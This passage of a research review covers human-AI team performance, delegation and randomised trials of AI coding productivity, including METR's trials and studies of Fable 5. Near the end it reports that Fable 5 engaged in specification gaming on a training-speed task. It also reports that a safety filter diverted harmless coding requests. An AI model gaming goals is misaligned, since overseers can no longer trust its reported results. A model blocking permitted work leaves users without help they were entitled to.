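The shortfall of 0.35 is less certain than the gain of 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, and the experiments that report one may differ from the rest. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The gain for people may be overestimated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains in both analyses, which can happen when small studies that find nothing stay unpublished. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so it must mostly cover models from before 2026.

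Some human-AI teams are more accurate than either member alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%, and teams with either model outperformed their better member. After allowing for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

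The gain with Llama is more surprising because the model was right less often than the people it helped, so copying its answers would have lowered their scores. People improved even on questions the AI had failed when tested alone. However, a model that fails a question when asked once may get it right after a follow-up, so the AI may have been able to answer some of these questions.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with a model only partly overlaps with skill at answering the questions alone. People whose prompts showed more awareness of what information the model had gained more from using it, although they did no better on their own.

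They then applied the same method to a 2021 experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. These teams gained only on questions the AI got right, and they did worse than people working without its advice on every question it got wrong. This suggests that conversation helps people catch errors, though the two experiments also differed in their tasks and AI systems. Conversation is unlikely to be enough by itself, since teams using generative AI still fall short on average in the October update.

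### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

A team can lose to its own AI in two ways. **Over-reliance** means following advice that is wrong, and **under-reliance** means ignoring advice that is right. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, studied when an AI should advise people and when it should replace them. In an appendix, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta prove that the AI is more accurate by itself when

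(AI's odds of being right) / (person's odds of being right) > (share of wrong advice ignored) / (share of right advice ignored).

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The share of wrong advice that people ignore is calculated from cases they would have got right alone, and the share of right advice they ignore is calculated from cases they would have got wrong alone.

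Suppose an engineer is right about 70% of code changes, a model is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. Cases where only the model is right are then about 1.7 times as common as cases where only the engineer is right. If she ignores 60% of the model's wrong advice and 30% of its right advice when they disagree, she is twice as likely to ignore wrong advice as right advice. Because 2 is greater than 1.7, the team does better than the model, but only by 81% to 80%. With a newer model that is right 95% of the time, the first ratio rises to about 8, and the same habits give the team 89% accuracy, six points below the model. To improve on the newer model, she would have to be more than eight times as likely to ignore wrong advice as right advice.

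In the 2021 experiment with one-way advice, Riedl and Weidmann found that teams achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they could have had by always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the AI's. Participants differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. Some who scored well with an accurate AI may have done so because they deferred to it, and would probably have done badly with a less accurate one.

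Even good AI advice can make people less useful as a check on the AI. According to *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), Fügener and co-authors found in 2021 that AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge that only people contributed. Small groups benefited from the AI, while larger groups could end up worse off. This would make sense if groups do well because their members make different mistakes, and AI advice leads them all to make the AI's mistakes instead.

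How much people rely on an AI also depends on how good they think it is, and they can be slow to learn how good it actually is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: detecting errors in grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions.

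Each participant saw ten questions of each kind, for a total of 7,200 trials. For every question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the standard rule for learning from evidence, Bayes' rule, prescribes. If the evidence justified raising an estimate from 50% to 60%, they would typically raise it to only about 55%. They also partly carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. A participant who rated it ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of another.

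Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because an AI that does well at one task is often good at others, and participants had not yet seen any evidence about the new task. The carry-over was misleading here, though, because the AI's accuracy varied so much between tasks.

These opinions affected what people delegated. Rating the AI ten points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while ten points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. So an engineer who first tries a model on a task it does badly may keep delegating too little on tasks it does well. She might also carry her poor opinion over to the model's successor, although the experiment varied only the task.

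### Choosing what to hand over

Even people who know exactly how accurate an AI is can delegate badly, because they also need to know which questions they would get wrong themselves. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. They recruited 449 people online and had each of them sort 100 photographs using ten labels. Some people worked alone, while others learned an image classifier's overall accuracy and could then hand it any photograph. The researchers also tested the reverse, with the classifier passing a photograph to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below people's average accuracy.

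| Who decides | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 72% |
| Person, who may delegate to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI, which may delegate to the person | 87% |
| Best possible division | 90% |

The classifier gained ten points by delegating to people who were less accurate than it was. People gained only two points by delegating to the classifier, a gain that could be due to chance. In the AI-led arrangement, people labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers would have counted. In practice, people would receive only the photographs that were hard for the classifier, and they might tire of them or try harder.

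Reluctance to use the AI doesn't explain why people delegated so badly. In a second experiment, Fügener and colleagues asked 453 people to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. They advised one group to delegate every photograph rated below 4, and the software did so automatically for another group. Delegation rose from 13% of photographs to about 34% in both groups, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule, about the same as the 77% the classifier achieved alone.

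People's certainty was a good guide to difficulty on the easier photographs but almost useless on the hard ones, so they delegated the wrong photographs even though they followed the rule. Engineers may have the same problem with a fault that is harder than it looks.

The classifier delegated well because its stated confidence was accurate. Its average confidence was 76.9%, almost exactly its true accuracy. When the researchers reduced the resolution of the photographs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 54%, but passing the photographs it was uncertain about to people still raised accuracy by about nine percentage points.

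Some recent language models also choose well when to involve a person, as in the maze experiment in *Who Takes the Lead?*. Li and colleagues paired each of four models with a person, always one of the researchers, to solve five-by-five mazes. The model and the person each controlled a marker, and the team finished when either marker reached the exit. On every turn, the model either moved its own marker or gave the turn to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. The model had a description of the whole maze, while the person saw only the area nearby. Across 480 games, the researchers varied whether the model started two moves closer to the exit, the person did, or neither did.

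The models also attempted 50 mazes alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Command A+ solved all of them, Qwen 3.8 27B solved 49 and Command R, an older model, solved 11. The three strong models gave the person the first turn in about 80% of games when the person was closer, and in at most 5% otherwise. Command R showed no such pattern, giving the person the first turn in 43% of games when the person was closer and in 55% when neither was.

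When the person was closer, the teams with GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 5.45 turns to finish. The model's own marker would have needed at least seven, so giving turns to the person helped. The comparison has no score for the person alone, so it is unclear whether this was synergy. The choice of who should take a turn is also unusually easy in a maze, because the model can count the steps on each route. A coding agent has no comparable way to measure how close its user is to understanding a fault.

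### Remedies

Many researchers have tried to help people judge an AI's advice by showing its confidence or explaining its answer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference on average. In the October 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains for people working with AI over people working alone.

Explanations may help people only when they can find out which explanations were misleading. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. When people saw explanations and learned the correct answer after each question, the teams beat their better member by about 0.3. Without that feedback, teams that saw explanations fell short by about 0.3. This makes sense because wrong answers can come with fluent explanations, and people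 need examples of explained answers that were right and wrong to learn to tell them apart. But the positive result comes from only 24 comparisons and could be due to chance. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned who received feedback.

Fügener and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in February 2021, for a revised version of their paper. After each photograph, 141 people saw their own answer, the classifier's answer and the correct one. They scored 54.4%, compared with 53.4% for a group without feedback, and delegated no more often. This agrees with Berger and colleagues' finding that feedback without explanations made no difference. The test is weak, however, because both groups scored about 20 points lower than participants in the earlier experiments, which suggests that many people were making little effort.

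Dividing the task seems more promising than improving the advice. In the first meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. In the updated meta-analysis, division of labour was associated with higher synergy and larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

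Fügener, Walzner and Gupta found a compatible result for classifying images. The best arrangement gave the relatively easy images to the AI alone and the relatively difficult ones to people alone, and combined people and the AI where they were about equally good. Because people judged hard photographs so poorly, records of past results would probably be a better basis for sorting tasks this way than the opinion of whoever does the work.

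### From thirty questions to days of work

Berger and colleagues report that a participant in the typical study in the first meta-analysis did about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. An engineer who uses the same model every day for a month sees which of its changes break and gradually learns what to check. The experiments therefore probably understate how well experienced users can judge a model's work, at least until a new release behaves differently.

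The questions in these experiments are also usually separate, so a mistake on one does not affect the next. In a week's work on the ticket company's booking system, a wrong assumption on Monday about which time zone the database uses could, by Friday, have spoiled everything that depends on it. Average accuracy on separate questions is a poor guide to how soon an engineer would notice the mistake or how much work she would have to redo.

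Experiments can also miss the value of catching rare errors. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a person who prevents a few very serious mistakes may be worth including even if an AI is more accurate on average. A flaw that appears in one code change in 500 would turn up in only about 6% of 30-question sessions. An experiment could therefore show no benefit from including an engineer, even when catching that flaw is the main reason to employ her.

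Participants in these experiments also start with a question that someone else has chosen, and often with a list of possible answers. An engineer at work may have to figure out which of several complaints describe the same fault, whether it is worth fixing, and what fix the customer would accept. She can also run the program, add a test or ask the colleague who wrote the code. These differences might help the team more than the model alone, because she knows things about the company that nobody has written down. They might equally help an agent that can run far more tests than she can in the same time.

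## Randomised trials of technical work with and without AI

In most of the laboratory experiments, people answered separate questions that someone else had chosen. Randomised trials of technical work use longer tasks, sometimes from the participants' own work, and randomly decide who may use AI or on which tasks. If everyone follows the rules and finishes the work, a difference between work with and without AI that is too large to be chance must come from the AI.

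### Trials of early assistants

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, when it suggested code as people typed. They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server that had to pass 12 automatic tests, and paid more for faster work. In each group, 35 people finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 56%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 21% to 89%. Participants underestimated the effect, guessing that Copilot made people 35% more productive.

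A small server written from scratch is an easy case for AI. The model's training data probably included many similar programs, and the code didn't have to fit into an existing system.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports trials of Copilot in ordinary company work. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers before their colleagues. Many ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders the following February raised this to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on developers who took up Copilot because of the offer. For example, if 40% of a group takes up a tool and the whole group's output rises by 10%, the users' output must have risen by about 25%.

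Across the three companies, users completed 26% more pull requests a week, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The effect on quality differed between companies. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat larger share of changes, while at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure, because a developer can split the same work into more of them.

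In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts the results. On an assignment about inventing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 32% higher. On a brand strategy case, the right answer depended on hints in interview notes that GPT-4 missed. Among consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short lesson in prompting.

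Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of what a model can do the "jagged technological frontier", because a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person. The average gain across tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

The results also depend on what researchers measured. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants. A single study typically uses five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

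### METR's trial of early 2025

METR tried to avoid both artificial tasks and unreliable counts of output. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had more than a million lines of code.

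Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting AI-assisted work into smaller tasks. They did the work, submitted it for the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported their total time. METR paid them $150 an hour.

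When the developers could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, and mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI available, with an interval from +2% to +39%.

By the developers' own forecasts, the tasks that drew AI happened to be slightly larger, at 116 minutes of unaided work compared with 106. The plain averages therefore exaggerate the slowdown, at 34%. To adjust for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

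log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast) + error.

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is of how long the task would take without AI. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1, so the 19% slowdown corresponds to a b of about 0.17. The interval is calculated as if the 246 tasks were independent, but they came from only 16 developers. If AI suits some developers much better than others, the result is less certain than the interval indicates.

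Before the study, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. Peng and colleagues' freelancers, however, underestimated the time AI saved them, so we can't correct people's own estimates simply by lowering them.

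The developers did have some idea of where AI would help. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest time savings, of at least a third. The slowdown grew as their predictions became less optimistic.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

METR examined 20 possible explanations, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. It judged five likely to have contributed, nine unclear and six unlikely. Because the study included so few developers, these judgements are suggestive at best.

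The developers' optimism about AI is one likely explanation for the slowdown. They could ignore AI on any task, so access to it should not have slowed down anyone who judged its usefulness correctly and only wanted to save time. METR's later theorem about uplift assumes accurate beliefs, which these developers lacked.

The developers also knew their projects extremely well. They slowed down more on the kinds of task they had most experience with and when they needed little outside documentation. One developer who had never used a particular feature of the version-control system Git thought AI had saved three hours.

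Two further explanations concern the projects. Large, complicated codebases gave the models more to misunderstand, and some developers complained of unwanted edits in unrelated parts of the code. Many of the constraints on a change were also undocumented, such as the need to keep an odd-looking line for compatibility with old data.

The last likely explanation is that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions in Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings of work where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

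An unreliable model can slow down a developer who knows the code well and still speed up a newcomer. Suppose a developer can write a change herself in 20 minutes and accepts 44% of the model's attempts. Asking the model saves her about 9 minutes on average, but she loses time overall if prompting, waiting and checking take 10 minutes. A newcomer who would need an hour for the same change saves about 26 minutes before subtracting the time for those steps.

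For the nine unclear explanations, METR found evidence on both sides or very little at all.

| Possible explanation | Reason to believe it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment led developers to overuse AI | Several said it sometimes did | No clear difference for those who said they used AI as normal |
| The tasks were untypical | They were shorter than usual and left out reviews and design discussions | Developers called them standard work |
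| Developers did more on each task with AI | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, though this could be chance | Those who said they did more slowed down less |
| Developers chose the order of their tasks | They could have saved their best hours for work without AI | None reported doing so |
| They traded speed for ease | Some found AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards | Others noticed no difference in effort |
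| First versions were worse with AI | Work after review took 15 minutes instead of 9 | The difference could be chance, and the quality looked similar |
| They used the tools badly | Only 44% had used Cursor before, and the one developer with over 50 hours in it was faster with AI | Those with prior experience slowed down about as much |
| They waited for the model | Some waited minutes for large changes | Waiting took about 4% of their time |
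| They got too little out of the models | More computation per task might have made the output more reliable | Earlier trials that found gains also used little |

METR's evidence against the remaining six explanations for the slowdown is fairly strong. Developers who used a similar editor with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor probably did not cause the slowdown. METR saw AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks that were meant to be done without it. Developers who finished everything they had committed to still slowed down by 21%. Timing the work from screen recordings gave nearly the same slowdown as the developers' own reports, and other ways of calculating the effect gave similar results. Most developers also used the best models available at the time.

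So the slowdown was probably real for these developers, but much of it came from circumstances that many engineers don't share. METR thought the result was compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. It also had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to these projects by itself, although it typically left out tests and documentation or broke the project's style rules. A better model could plausibly avoid these problems.

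### The trial that began in August 2025

METR started another trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It involved 57 developers, 10 of them from the earlier trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases, some of which were smaller and newer than those used before. METR kept much the same method but paid developers $50 an hour.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
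|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer results are consistent with no effect, but the change from +19% to −18% is larger than expected from chance alone if the two estimates are treated as independent. This is some evidence that AI had become more useful to such developers, although the ten who came back may not be typical of the original 16.

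METR (2026) nevertheless judged the data an unreliable measure of AI's effect on these developers' work, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it.

A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, which lowers the estimated benefit of AI if they were the ones who gained most from it. This explanation assumes that developers' expectations of how much AI helps them are at least somewhat accurate. The early-2025 trial only partly supports that assumption, because its developers were wrong about the average effect but better at judging which tasks AI would help with.

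Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but 2 hours with it. To see the effect, suppose an engineer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them. Her total falls from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. The measured saving would be only 14% if she withheld three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, and zero if she withheld all five.

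The lower pay probably made both problems worse, since it compensated people less for working in a way they disliked. It could also have moved the estimate in either direction by changing who volunteered, and it makes the two trials harder to compare.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their tasks without it. Suppose a developer forecasts two hours for each of two tasks, but one turns out to need six and the developer gives up on it. Only the two-hour task enters the average for work without AI, so unaided work looks faster than it was, which would also hide some of the gain from AI. Adjusting for forecasts doesn't correct this, because both tasks had the same forecast.

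The direction of the error is less certain when developers ran agents in parallel, because they often did something else while an agent worked. A developer who reported all the elapsed time would understate how much working time she saved. But if she forgot some of the time she spent checking on the agent, she would overstate the saving.

METR mentions two lesser problems, and it is also unclear in which direction they skew the results. Some developers chose different kinds of task because they had agents, and some produced work of different quality with AI, for instance by writing more or fewer tests.

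METR thinks the estimates are probably lower bounds and that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026. This seems right, because the most serious distortions all make the estimated speedup too low. The size of the error is much harder to judge. METR notes that the missing developers and tasks appear to be a minority, which limits the bias, but they include the heaviest users of AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to look for variation that might show how much was missing. AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. The largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25%.

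TFD then supposed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing from the data. It assumed that the benefit from AI on the missing tasks exceeded the average by as much as it did on tasks with large predicted savings, and that the missing developers gained as much as the developer in the data who gained the most. Under these assumptions, the overall saving is about 20%.

TFD offers this as a rough exercise, gives no margins of error and deliberately chose a dividing line that produced large differences. The result also can't be an upper limit, because if developers withheld every task that took 2 hours instead of 20, a saving of 90%, the remaining data would not show it. Still, the exercise suggests that the missing cases would have to be quite different from the recorded ones to turn a 6% saving into a several-fold speed-up.

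### When nobody wants to be in the control group

Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. The company kept the months of data it had already collected. By late 2025, METR had a similar problem, but it was losing participants before they started.

Randomised trials of work with and without AI are least reliable where AI is most useful. As models improve, more developers will refuse to work without them and will withhold more tasks from the trials, so the measured gain could stay flat or fall while the real gain rises.

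METR has considered several remedies. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or set everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did, so that nobody can withhold the tasks that suit AI best. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. That would reduce the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but even more developers would probably refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. Its pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 avoids the difficulty by giving everyone a model.

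Another option is to give the control group a weaker AI tool. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) did this partly because participants assigned to work without AI often use it anyway. The study randomly assigned computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The 54 students in the analysis built a variation of noughts and crosses as a web page, then answered questions about their own code and extended it with only the chatbot's help.

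The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their code considerably less well. They did only slightly better at extending it, and did worse after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the better code these students started with. Both groups had AI, so the trial can't measure the full gain over working without it. Completion times alone would miss the weaker understanding, which makes an agent's code harder for an engineer to check or repair.

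### Novices in a real laboratory

Researchers can still keep a control group from using AI if they control the workplace. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work on a series of biology tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The researchers supplied the computers and blocked AI tools for the control group. Only four people in that group later reported occasional AI use. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

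Models already did very well on written tests of biological knowledge, but access to AI did not significantly increase the work people completed. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core series of tasks. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but each difference could be due to chance. Combining the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

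That range includes both a modest loss and a large gain. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence against mid-2025 models having a very large effect on novices, but it can't distinguish a useful effect from none.

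The result was different when the whole task took place on a computer. In the 2026 study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models answered over 17% of biology questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices without them. The contrast fits the idea that a model's knowledge helps less when a person must also do unfamiliar work by hand, although the two experiments used different tasks and measures.

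### Trials with newer models

Trials lag behind the models people now use. In May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* reviewed the research on productivity and described every study it covered as a test of code completion or chat. That description is slightly too broad, because developers in METR's early-2025 trial used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where they could use AI. But agents then were far weaker than those available in late 2026.

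Even a trial published in October 2026 may involve an older model. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied four engineers who program industrial robots. To protect customers' data, their company could only use a model that ran on its own server, so the researchers connected Claude Code to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On each of two days, eight weeks apart, the engineers did half their tasks with the agent and half without. Those who used it in the morning on the first day used it in the afternoon on the second.

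The agent made the four participants neither faster nor better, except at writing highly repetitive code. Their results with it improved by the second day, but the researchers had by then given it a programming manual and other background, so practice may not have been the only cause. Four people are too few for a general estimate, and the model was much weaker than the best models. Still, many companies with confidential data face the same restriction, and a trial of the strongest commercial model would be less informative for them.

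In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked both to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), that team succeeded in about half the time and completed more tasks. With only one team in each condition, much of the difference could have come from who was on which team.

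The team with Claude had used Opus 4.1, according to *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), which describes a follow-up ten months later. There, the newer Opus 4.7 worked without a human team, though a researcher connected the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. It was roughly 20 times faster than the quickest human team on the tasks that could be compared, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams*. The follow-up did not include a team of people working with Opus 4.7, so nobody knows whether such a team would have done better than the model alone or slowed it down.

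## Comparing teams that use older and newer models

Randomly assigning people an older or a newer model measures the gain from one release to the next without timing any unaided work. Many of the developers whom Becker and colleagues lost from METR's second trial might have agreed to use an older model for half their work. Suppose a task takes an engineer 12 hours alone, 6 with the older model and 4 with the newer one. Her uplift is 12/6 = 2 with the older model and 12/4 = 3 with the newer, so the newer model makes her 3/2 = 1.5 times as fast as the older one. Dividing 6 by 4 gives the same answer, because the 12 hours cancel out.

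The time engineers take without AI is also becoming harder to interpret. According to *Cyborg evals*, engineers now depend so heavily on language models that they work more slowly without one than engineers did before such models existed. In the paper's example, a task that took an unaided engineer 8 hours in 2024 now takes 20. An engineer who does it in 6 hours with AI would look more than three times as fast as today's unaided engineers, but only a third faster than those of 2024.

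Because both groups use a model, a gain of zero could mean that neither model helps or that both do the job perfectly. Researchers also can't multiply a release-to-release gain from one study by an uplift from another unless the people and tasks are similar.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes running such comparisons routinely, on about 50 tasks that are economically important, fairly hard and easy to grade. If the tasks take an hour each on average, it estimates a cost of roughly $10,000 per new model. Each task would need different engineers for each model, because anyone who has seen a task before will be faster the second time.

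According to the post, the choice of tasks can also distort the result. AI companies train new models on the kinds of work that engineers do now and that a computer can easily check, so a test made up of such work will probably overstate the gain across the whole job. Engineers' work also changes. They used to build the basic parts of web pages by hand, but moved on to other things when Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over most of that work.

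### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR's pilot, which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud described on 30 November 2026, applied this design to a single task, speeding up a fine-tuning script. METR found that people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

That figure is fair if the Opus 4.6 teams were still making progress in the eighth hour. But if they had been stuck since the fifth, they reached their result in five hours, and the speed-up would be only 5/4.4, or about 1.1. The figure could also understate what Fable 5 adds, because its teams still had 3.6 hours left to reach results that the other teams might never have reached.

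The time saved also doesn't measure how much better the final script was. Suppose the script takes 100 minutes to run at first. The Opus 4.6 teams bring it down to 50 minutes in eight hours, while the Fable 5 teams reach 50 minutes after 4.4 hours and 45 minutes after eight. The newer model saves almost half the working time needed to reach 50 minutes, but after eight hours the Fable 5 teams' script takes only 10% less time to run than the Opus 4.6 teams' script.

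The pilot timed only active human work, so a model that can work longer between instructions will look faster even if the whole job takes longer or uses more computing power.

Agents are unusually well suited to reducing a script's running time because they can change the script, time it and try again without asking anyone. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a similar task, in which models worked by themselves to make a small image classifier train as quickly as possible on one chip while still reaching 94% accuracy. Fable 5 achieved the best result yet but also engaged in specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. Any score based on speed is open to this, because the easiest way to speed up training is often to train less well.

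This also makes it important to know what the people in such a study add. The 1.8-fold speed-up is the difference between two kinds of team, so it could come almost entirely from a model that would have done nearly as well alone. If Fable 5 could match the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 teams with a few minutes of human attention, most of the 4.4 hours would have been unnecessary.

METR published the pilot as a research note, which it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research. The result comes from one script, so even a precise estimate would not show how much the gain varies between tasks. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the method works than evidence that Fable 5 makes researchers 1.8 times as fast in general.

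### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied far more people, doing work they had chosen themselves. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. The developers who lost the newer model had therefore not chosen to give it up. *Beyond Code* (2025) had used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in a similar way, with developers in France or Portugal for comparison, but it compared AI with no AI rather than a newer model with an older one.

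Claude Code normally adds a line to each code change with the name of the model that helped write it, and this line also appears in the public descriptions of some developers' pull requests. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who worked with Fable 5 during its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests that became part of the project within seven days.

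Hua used a method called **difference-in-differences**, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. Suppose Fable 5 users' merge rate fell from 94% to 91% when they lost access, while the other group's fell from 92% to 91%. The extra fall of 2 points would be the estimated effect of losing the model. Hua's version allows for each developer's usual merge rate and for anything that affected everyone on a given day:

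merged = developer's usual rate + day effect + phase effect for Fable 5 users + error.

The phase effect compares Fable 5 users' results in each of three phases with their results during the suspension. The three phases are before the release, the first three days after it, and after access returned. Hua averaged the effects for the two phases when users had Fable 5, so that one unusual week would matter less.

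The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua tried many other ways of weighting and analysing the data, and only one gave a statistically significant result, a gain of 3.6 points when every developer counted equally and all their pull requests were included. The method assumes that the two groups' merge rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This was roughly true when neither group had Fable 5, as the gap between them changed by 2.6 points from the weeks before the release to the suspension, which could be chance.

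These developers did not always use Fable 5 when they had access to it. The model appeared in 82% of their pull requests in the first three days, under 1% during the suspension and 27% afterwards. Adjusting for this, Hua estimated a gain of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

The restored Fable 5 was also a weaker product. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Anthropic had added a safety filter that sent harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8 more often. On Mercor's software benchmark, the restored model scored 54.8%, about 10 points less than in June, while Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. Fable 5's lead had roughly halved from the 20 points reported in Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Until 7 July, subscribers could also use no more than half their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

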